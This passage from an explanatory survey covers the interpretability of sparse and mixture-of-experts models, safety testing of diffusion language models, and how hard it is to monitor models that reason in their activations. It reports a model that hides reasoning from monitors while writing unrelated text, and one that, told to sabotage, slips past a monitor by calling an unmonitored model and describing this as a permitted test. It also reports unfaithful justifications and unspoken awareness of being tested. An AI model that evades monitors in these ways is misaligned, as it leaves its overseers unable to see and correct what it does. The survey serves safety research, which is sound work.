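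To check the labels, the researchers wrote prompts that should activate each of 30 OLMoE experts. The targeted expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, it was idle 80% of the time. The 80% figure is weak evidence, since OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per token and a randomly picked expert would be idle about 88% of the time.

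In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) came to the nearly opposite conclusion that a typical expert does a loose collection of mostly unrelated jobs. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features into about 50 topics. An expert with a single speciality would have all 20 features in one topic, while random features would fall into about 17. The average was 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

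Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering much. Training also pushes the router to spread each batch of text evenly across the experts, which can split a single topic among many of them. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found only a weak match between routing and the topics people would recognise.

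Both sets of results could be right. A label based on the passages where an expert contributes most would describe its main function and could miss its other functions. Someone who tries to remove a dangerous ability by switching off the expert whose label mentions it might therefore also remove unrelated abilities and leave part of the dangerous one in other experts.

Explanations of the router are still rough. Lasy and colleagues had a language model use explanations to predict when an expert in gpt-oss-20b would run. It scored 0.49 with explanations built from sparse autoencoder features, and 0.30 with explanations based only on which tokens each expert receives.

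### Experts that write to separate places

Ordinary experts look less readable when researchers examine their combined output instead of the neurons inside them. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models on 10 billion tokens each, along with their own new design. They had a language model describe what each number in an MLP layer's output responded to. The readability score measures how much better each number's description fitted it than other numbers' descriptions did.

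| Model | Readability of raw output | Readability after a sparse autoencoder | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 0.489 | 2.452 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.268 | Not reported | 2.22 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 0.523 | 0.556 | 2.417 |

In an ordinary mixture of experts, all the chosen experts add their results into the same places, which blurs any specialisation. In the new design, each expert reads the token's whole vector but writes to a single number that no other expert writes to. The design's raw output was slightly more readable than the dense model's output was after a sparse autoencoder had processed it. The new design was worse at prediction, though, as the ordinary mixture of experts gave the correct next token about 22% more probability on average.

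Mankash and colleagues also used the readable numbers directly, to detect hazardous requests and push the model towards refusing them. The model's next token began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same approach produced only two refusals on the dense model. The test measured a single token from a small model, so the approach is still far from a working safeguard.

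### Transformers with almost all their weights removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the architecture much more drastically. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero. Ordinary models seem to pack many unrelated concepts into each neuron, and the researchers hoped that giving neurons fewer connections would reduce this.

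The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text in code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm deleted as much of the model as it could while keeping the average loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Deleting a part meant fixing its activation at its average value. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

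The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model uses it. This circuit could do the task by itself, and the model failed without it.

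Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The model decided whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Safety researchers would like to predict more serious failures in this way.

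Even this circuit was hard to isolate. Its 6 main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without already knowing the task. Each of the three circuits they explained in detail took a researcher about a day.

The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because GPUs' Tensor Cores work on whole blocks, so they run no faster when the zeros are scattered. An H100's other circuits can skip scattered zeros but are about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights could not match one designed for dense weights, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

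### Do the small circuits explain the model?

A small circuit is only useful for safety if it reflects how the full model works. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment with short English sentences. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the deletion algorithm could also find circuits for things the model didn't do.

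In one test, Drori used the algorithm to look for a circuit that followed a nonsense rule, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. In another test, the full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time on a new type of sentence, but many of the extracted circuits almost always gave the wrong one.

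Drori blames the deletion algorithm and says the results are weak evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Drori set deleted activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which Drori thinks may have given more faithful circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by studying individual weights instead of extracting circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This is good evidence that sparsity itself makes a model easier to understand, although most of the nonzero weights in the sparse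 models had no short rule that passed the test.

### Could this work for models of a useful size?

Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They found that widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If sparse models still needed 100 times as much training compute at large scale, which is the lower estimate, matching a dense model that took 10,000 H100s four months to train would take a million H100s for the same four months. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra compute a "terrible cost" and describes having to train a new model as a downside the team accepted in return for clean circuits.

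Lower computing costs wouldn't solve every problem. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's announcement of the work, pointed out that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons. Gao and colleagues accept that circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous and that people might need AI to understand them. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways no simple description can capture.

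Other forms of sparsity may require fewer extra resources. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. A language model's descriptions of these neurons predicted with 86.6% accuracy when they would be active, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. Cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the loss the same required an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide. Mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLPs by more than that, so Korznikov and colleagues think the method might scale to larger models. Their model has five layers and was trained only on children's stories.

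For now, deliberately sparse models are more promising as research instruments than as replacements for ordinary models. One use is to check other tools. Korznikov and colleagues knew which vectors their model's neurons added to the residual stream, so they could test whether a sparse autoencoder would find them. The autoencoder's closest features averaged only 0.465 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, a similar tool that learns to imitate the MLP's whole computation, reached 0.709. Researchers can't run this check on an ordinary model because they don't know which features a tool should find.

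Gao and colleagues also want to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two, so that a change to one readable part of the sparse model produces a matching change in the dense model. They suggest doing this for a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model. So far they have tried it on two tasks in a four-layer model. It worked well for choosing between single and double quotation marks, and less well for deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon.

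## Testing models that do not write one token at a time

Recurrent and sparse models still generate their answers one token at a time, so tests that judge a model by its answers work on them unchanged. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once, in no fixed order, and some can change words they have already filled in. Testers can still grade the finished answers, but many standard tests use the exact probability a model assigns to a text, which a diffusion model can't easily supply. Some safety filters also check an answer while the model is generating it, when a diffusion model's text may still have gaps or change.

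### The steps of a test

In a typical test, a program puts each question into a prompt template, which adds instructions and sometimes a few solved examples. The program sends the prompt to the model, passes the output to a grader, and averages the grades into a score.

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program, gets answers from a model in two main ways. In generation, the model writes an answer and the program extracts the relevant part, such as a number. In likelihood scoring, the program supplies several candidate answers instead of having the model write one, and counts the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's choice.

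Likelihood scoring is easy with a model that writes one token at a time, because the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots$$

A single run of the model over the text gives every factor.

Agent tests add tools that the model can call, such as a database search. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) contains 1,000 such tasks in fields including medicine and cybersecurity. Some require a tool whose result the model couldn't guess, while others provide the same tools but need only a direct answer. A set of rules and two language models then vote on what went wrong in each recorded run, such as the model skipping a tool it needed or ignoring the result.

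| Step | Needs tokens in a fixed order | Needs exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the prompt template | No | No |
| Generating an answer | No, but the settings differ | No |
| Likelihood scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Calling a tool | No, but the call must have the right format | No |
| Grading a finished answer or outcome | No | No |
| Filtering text while the model writes it | Yes | No |

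### How a masked diffusion model writes

The best-known open diffusion language model is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch with 8 billion parameters. It is a transformer, but each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. During training, the team replaced a random share of the tokens in each text with a mask symbol, and the model learned to predict the missing tokens. It writes an answer in four steps:

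1. Start with a row of masks after the prompt.
2. Predict a token for every mask.
3. Keep some of the predictions, usually the most confident ones, and mask the rest again.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no masks remain.

Suppose a model is asked where the Statue of Liberty stands, and the answer "New York" is two tokens long. With both positions masked, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.4 in the first position and "York" a probability of 0.3 in the second. Filling in "New" first raises the probability of "York" to 0.9, while filling in "York" first raises the probability of "New" to 0.8.

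The probability of the whole answer now depends on the procedure. If the model fills both positions in one step, it fills each independently of the other, so the probability is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the model may well produce "Los York". If it fills one position per step, the probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from left to right and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from right to left. If it picks the order at random, the probability is the average, 0.30.

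Two tokens have only two orders, but 20 tokens have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, so nobody can compute that average exactly for a text of ordinary length. Nie and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. They mask a random number $l$ of the answer's $L$ tokens, compute

$$\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{prompt and visible tokens}),$$

and average the results of many random draws. For "New York", half the draws mask both tokens, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. A quarter mask only "New" and give 0.8² = 0.64, and a quarter mask only "York" and give 0.9² = 0.81. Averaging the logarithms gives

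$$0.12^{1/2} \times 0.64^{1/4} \times 0.81^{1/4} \approx 0.294,$$

slightly below the true value of 0.30. Because single draws vary so much, the LLaDA team needed 128 of them for a stable estimate, and over 1,000 with another formula that has the same average.

Even a perfect estimate would describe a model that fills positions in random order. In use, LLaDA usually fills the most confident ones first.

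### How much the score depends on the settings

Likelihood scoring therefore needs new code. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) stopped using the bound for multiple-choice tests of their new model, iLLaDA. They reveal a candidate answer one token at a time, each time choosing the remaining token to which the model gives the highest probability, and multiply the probabilities. If the two tokens of "New York" had probabilities of 0.4 and then 0.9 when revealed, the answer would score 0.36. They stress that this score is "not a likelihood estimate", but it needs no random draws. It raised iLLaDA's results on three benchmarks by 0.6, 1.3 and 2.3 points compared with likelihood scoring. The same model could therefore pass or fail a safety rule with a fixed pass mark depending on which method the tester used.

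The settings for generation can matter much more. In the original LLaDA study, Nie and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which predictions to keep on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model got 72.0% right when it kept predictions at random, but only 12.9% when it kept the most confident ones. Its training examples had been padded with many end-of-text tokens, so its most confident prediction was often that the answer had ended. It scored 73.8% when it generated the answer in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right and kept the most confident predictions within each block. The version without fine-tuning improved from 52.3% to 64.7% when it kept the most confident predictions instead of random ones. A tester who chose the settings using that version and then applied them to the fine-tuned model could have concluded that the fine-tuned model could barely do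 arithmetic.

A model's test scores can also depend on how many refinement steps it runs. Google retrained DiffusionGemma, a mixture-of-experts transformer released in 2026, from its ordinary model Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma starts from 256 random tokens instead of masks and can change any of them at every step. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), its average score on two difficult science and programming tests rose steadily up to 48 steps and little after that. A version from before the last stage of training kept improving up to 192 steps, and it often got stuck repeating itself when limited to 48.

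DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time with the same weights, so a tester can separate the effect of the writing procedure from the effect of the weights. The table gives scores from the technical report for models that reasoned before answering.

| Test | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
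| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service agent) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |

On the mathematics test, about four fifths of the gap in scores between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 comes from the way the text is generated. A test result for a diffusion model therefore applies to a particular combination of weights and generation settings. Google suggests that a service could switch between the two modes depending on how hard a request is and how quickly the user needs an answer. A developer who did this would have to run safety tests in both modes.

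### Refusals and safety reports

Inception Labs' *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that dozens of enterprises have put its earlier diffusion model, Mercury 2, into production.

Developers can apparently train these models to refuse harmful requests in the usual way. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA and Dream, a diffusion model made from one of Alibaba's Qwen transformers. The fine-tuned versions rarely complied with plainly harmful requests, while the versions without fine-tuning mostly complied. Signs of a refusal appeared within about the first 8% of the refinement steps. Nearly all of LLaDA's refusals followed the same apologetic pattern, so a grader that searches finished answers for that pattern should still work. Attacks designed for diffusion models can weaken these refusals, so testers can't rely only on attacks collected from ordinary models.

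Google built DiffusionGemma from a version of Gemma 4 that had already finished its training, including its safety training, and the two further stages of training could have weakened its refusals. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, states that the model went through the same safety evaluations as the Gemini models and produced "minimal policy violations" with no filters in place. But the card gives no figures and doesn't compare diffusion with writing one token at a time. It also describes results "across all model sizes", although DiffusionGemma comes in only one, so part of the statement may refer to the wider Gemma 4 family. The card is therefore weak evidence that refusals survived the conversion.

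### Filters that read text as it appears

Many services check an answer while the model is still writing it, so they can stop a harmful one early. The streaming filter in Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels every new token as safe, unsafe or controversial. *FreoStream* (2026) defines the task as judging each token from the user's request and the text before it.

Such a filter can't be used on a diffusion model without changes. LLaDA never changes a token once it has kept it, but it may fill in the fortieth word before the third, so the text before a given word can be full of gaps. DiffusionGemma can also revise tokens it has already chosen. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. Its top prediction for the answer was 9 at the fourth step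 and changed to 8 over the next three steps as it completed the reasoning. A filter reading these drafts could block an answer because of words the user would never have seen.

The obvious fix is to have the filter wait until a block of text is complete, then check it before the user sees it. This could work for DiffusionGemma, which finishes each block of 256 tokens before starting the next and doesn't change finished blocks. At the model's average speed of 1,479 tokens per second, a block takes about 0.17 seconds, so users would hardly notice the delay. Some filters for ordinary models also wait. *SentGuard* (2026) holds text in a buffer and checks it one sentence at a time.

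Waiting might even make the filter more accurate. *FreoStream* attributes two common faults of streaming filters, blocking harmless text on sensitive subjects and missing some attacks, to their lack of access to later text. A filter that reads a whole block has the later text for most of the words in it. This argument rests only on how the two systems work, so someone would have to measure the filter's accuracy on text from a diffusion model before it counted as successfully adapted.

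### Agent tests need fewer changes

An agent test needs the model to send actions in a format the software can read, and it grades what those actions achieve. In *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran existing agent tests on four diffusion models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the adaptation was putting the models behind a web server so the tests could call them like any other model. The household tasks, tools and rules for success stayed the same.

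LLaDA completed an average of 7.5% of tasks across three simulated environments, and the other three models completed 2% to 3.4%, compared with 45% for an ordinary Qwen model of similar size. The four models often repeated a failed action instead of trying another, and many of their tool calls had formatting errors. Rules for repairing the format helped little, since 86% of the outputs still failed. On a small version of Tau-Bench, which simulates customer service, some runs failed only because the software could not read the model's replies.

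Newer models have done much better. DiffusionGemma averaged 56.2% on the three parts of Tau2, a later version of that benchmark, against 68.2% for Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma is much larger than the models Lu and colleagues tested and began as a capable ordinary model, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion. But its result does show that a diffusion model can get a meaningful score on an agent test.

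Developers sometimes simplify an agent test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* lists a score of 22.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Agents usually work on these problems over many turns, but in this evaluation the model had to make a single edit. This is a reasonable test of programming, but it gives little evidence of how the model would behave as an agent.

### When a test runs but gives the wrong answer

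A test is valid if its score measures the behaviour people want to know about, and a test can run without errors and still be invalid. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, one part of the tool-calling test measured whether models refrained from calling a tool when none was needed. The best score, 99%, went to a diffusion model called Fast-dLLM v2, which almost never managed a correct tool call. Its calls were so badly formed that the software counted them as no call. A safety test that checks for calls to a dangerous tool could miss malformed calls in the same way and rate the model as cautious. The model might then become dangerous as soon as somebody fixed its formatting.

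DiffusionGemma had a milder problem of this kind. On MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images, it scored 54.3% when it reasoned before answering and 66.0% when it didn't. Google attributes the gap partly to the model sometimes omitting the tag that marks the end of its reasoning, even when the reasoning was correct. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such an error would make the model look safer than it was.

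These errors are fairly easy to find by reading the outputs. It is harder to notice when a new kind of model generalises differently, so that a correctly measured score no longer predicts what it used to. LLaDA was about as good as Meta's Llama 3 8B on general benchmarks, yet it failed at nearly all the agent tasks. Estimating its agent abilities from those benchmarks would have given a figure that was far too high. Underestimating a model is a greater concern for safety testers, because the model may be able to do something dangerous that its other scores give no reason to expect.

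LLaDA's recall also depends less on direction than GPT-4o's. Nie and colleagues gave models one line of a famous Chinese poem and asked for either the next line or the one before. GPT-4o got 82.7% right going forwards and 34.3% going backwards, while LLaDA got 48.8% and 42.4%. This matters when testing whether a model has memorised private data. An ordinary model that can give a person's address from their name may be unable to give the name from the address. A diffusion model may manage both, so a tester who gives it names and asks for addresses should also try the reverse.

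There is also evidence that tests carry over well. Engels and colleagues tested how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from what the model writes, and got similar results for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. They left out six datasets on which the comparison would have been meaningless, including one on which DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. They also point out that DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many blocks, which it writes in order from left to right. A model that refined its whole answer at once might differ more from Gemma 4.

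Test results can also fail to hold when the way a model writes stays the same, for instance if copies on analog chips differ slightly or if the model keeps learning after the test. DiffusionGemma's two modes use the same weights, which makes it unusually easy to isolate the effect of writing order. Google has already compared the model's abilities in the two modes. Running the same refusal tests in both would show how much its safety training depends on writing order.

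## Monitoring models that reason without writing it down

Diffusion models write in a different order, but their reasoning still appears as text. In latent reasoning, a model works through a problem in its activations and may write nothing until it gives the answer, so a chain-of-thought monitor has little or nothing to read. How much this matters depends on how much the model can work out between one readable token and the next, which researchers can now estimate from its architecture.

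### Why hard problems leave a written trail

In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, but never from a late layer back to an early one. A late layer's result can reach the early layers only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input to its next run. A model with 60 layers can therefore apply at most 60 layers in a row before it has to write a token.

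Making the layers wider helps with some problems but not others. A model can add up 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. But if the task is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some very large number, and repeat this a thousand times, each step needs the result of the one before. There is no known shortcut unless someone can factor the large number. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that some kinds of planning probably can't be done in a few parallel rounds either.

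Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, based a safety argument on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". For example, a model that needed long planning to steal a company's data would have to write at least part of the plan where a monitor could read it.

The argument doesn't cover misbehaviour simple enough to plan in a single pass through the layers. It also assumes that the model's written words mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this to hold because models learn to write by imitating people, but warn that enough training on getting answers right could weaken the link between the words and their apparent meaning.

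Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor chains of thought "fragile", partly because it depends on architecture. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists latent reasoning and changes to training rewards among the developments that could end it.

### Two designs that loosen the limit

In Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues published in 2024, the model feeds its final vector straight back into the first layer instead of using it to pick a token, so it doesn't write that step down. The vector can also carry much more information than a token. A token from a list of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits.

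In 2025, Geiping and colleagues proposed a less drastic design, the looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times for each token. It can still write out its reasoning, but it can do more unseen computation before producing each token.

If a 60-layer transformer were turned into a looped model that runs the first five layers once, the middle 50 eight times and the last five once, it would apply 5 + 400 + 5 = 410 layers in a row between readable tokens, almost seven times as many as before. If the original model instead reasoned like Coconut for 1,000 steps, it would apply 60,000 layers between readable tokens. An ordinary 60-layer model also applies 60,000 layers to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but an overseer can read a new token after every 60.

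Running 20 layers three times allows no more consecutive work than 60 ordinary layers, so looping doesn't necessarily make a model deep. But *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant, also from Geiping and colleagues, whose depth is much harder to limit. Its loops share the data they store for attention, so an early loop on one token can use the results of late loops on previous tokens. A chain of unwritten reasoning could then extend across the whole text.

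### Measuring the depth of unwritten reasoning

Layers are a poor unit because designers disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead imagine breaking a model's computation into a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the number of operations on the longest path that doesn't pass through anything readable. For the computation $f$ between one readable point and the next, they define depth as

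$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. The size limit excludes a gigantic lookup table, which could replace a long computation with a shallow one.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so they find a circuit that works and count its longest path, which gives an upper bound. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up. For a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, the count goes as follows:

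- The first hidden layer has a depth of 2, for one multiplication and one activation function.
- The second has a depth of 4, for a multiplication, two rounds of adding and an activation function.
- The output has a depth of 3, for a multiplication and two rounds of adding.

The total is 9. By the same method, Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 with 27 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does the count in seconds, though its figures are about 28% higher than their hand calculations. It gave 4,096 for a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The sparsity of mixture-of-experts models may therefore make monitoring slightly easier.

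Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, use a slightly different set of basic operations. They give a rough formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr).$$

With $d$ = 8,192 and $S$ = 131,072, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86. The table applies this to the example above.

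| Model | Layers in a row between readable tokens | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 60 layers | 60 | 5,160 |
| Looped, middle 50 layers run eight times | 410 | 35,260 |
| Coconut-style, 1,000 latent steps | 60,000 | 5,160,000 |

For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among openly available models with written reasoning. Mamba-style recurrence increases depth only moderately, because a computer can rearrange the updates to run largely in parallel. But a memory that stores activations from one conversation for use in the next leaves depth with no fixed limit, because each conversation can build on unreadable work from the last.

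### What counts as readable?

The result depends heavily on which points in the computation count as readable. Engels and colleagues measured DiffusionGemma at 608,016 if the drafts it passes between refinement steps count as unreadable, which is 28.6 times the figure for the matching Gemma 4 model. If the drafts count as readable, the result drops to 23,571, only 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

Sheffield and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a point is readable only if it meets three conditions:

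- The model learned to produce its outputs there from material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers haven't added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented reasoning tokens.
- Developers haven't modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

Averaging the vectors of several words, for instance, breaks the rule because the average doesn't correspond to anything in ordinary language. DiffusionGemma also breaks the rule, because it passes vectors between steps alongside its draft text.

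A developer can apply this rule before training, when the design is still easy to change, but it doesn't account for most of what happens during training. If a model's written reasoning gradually turns into gibberish, its tokens still count as readable. A low depth therefore doesn't show that monitoring works, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside direct tests.

### Does a leading model already do this?

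GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the most prominent model suspected of looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a report in *The Information* in which an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said that it uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who developed the Redwood measure, said that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

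OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but didn't deny that the model loops. If his figure is right, Astra is nothing like a scaled-up Coconut and still has to write out long reasoning. The change could still be significant. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Even a doubling would equal years of growth in depth at the usual rate.

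Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, read Astra's written reasoning, its actions or both, and answered questions about what Astra had done. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When the two models wrote equally long reasoning, most but not all of the gap disappeared. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently.

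Astra is also much better at controlling its written reasoning. Testers gave it problems along with instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one test, Astra was told to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

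Answering that question requires only a remembered fact, so it fits Korbak and colleagues' argument. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. But the range of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning has grown a lot. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of these tasks, measured by how long they take people, may have increased about tenfold.

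Monitors do better when they can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems, Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor that could see both. In one case where it did, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored model and described this as a permitted test.

OpenAI decided to release Astra largely because other tests suggested that it was better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour if it used both reasoning and actions, which would make the lower count weaker evidence of better behaviour. In OpenAI's separate monitoring tests, monitors that saw both generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, although those that saw only actions did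 better.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the architecture contributed. The company is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but this doesn't rule out an effect on monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think greater depth could be a significant part of it. The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

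OpenAI says it remains committed to being able to monitor its models, though not necessarily through their written reasoning. It has promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond an unspecified limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations.

Training might restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made written reasoning more useful to monitors, including in models where that usefulness had declined. It is still unclear how well the gains would survive further training or a model that tries to evade monitoring. The method also works by improving written reasoning, so it couldn't help with a model that writes none.

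### Translating activations into text

If a model doesn't write down its reasoning, overseers could try to translate its activations. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to do this.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a translator, built at Anthropic. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation from the residual stream and describes it in words. The second produces a reconstruction of the activation from that description alone. The team trains both copies together to make the reconstruction match the original as closely as possible, which pushes the first copy to include useful information in its description.

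When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the translator revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. They also found that AI agents given the translator did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents with other tools.

However, the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or easy to understand. The description only has to help the second copy reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but that doesn't guarantee that any single description is accurate.

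A simpler kind of tool looks for individual words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. It found reasoning steps that never appeared in the output. To build the lens, researchers measure how small changes in a layer's activations affect what comes later, then average the results over many positions in many texts. Some positions are very noisy, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations and learned to discard the groups that gave poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the improved lens more reliably found the intermediate results a model used.

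Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Would translation work on latent reasoning?

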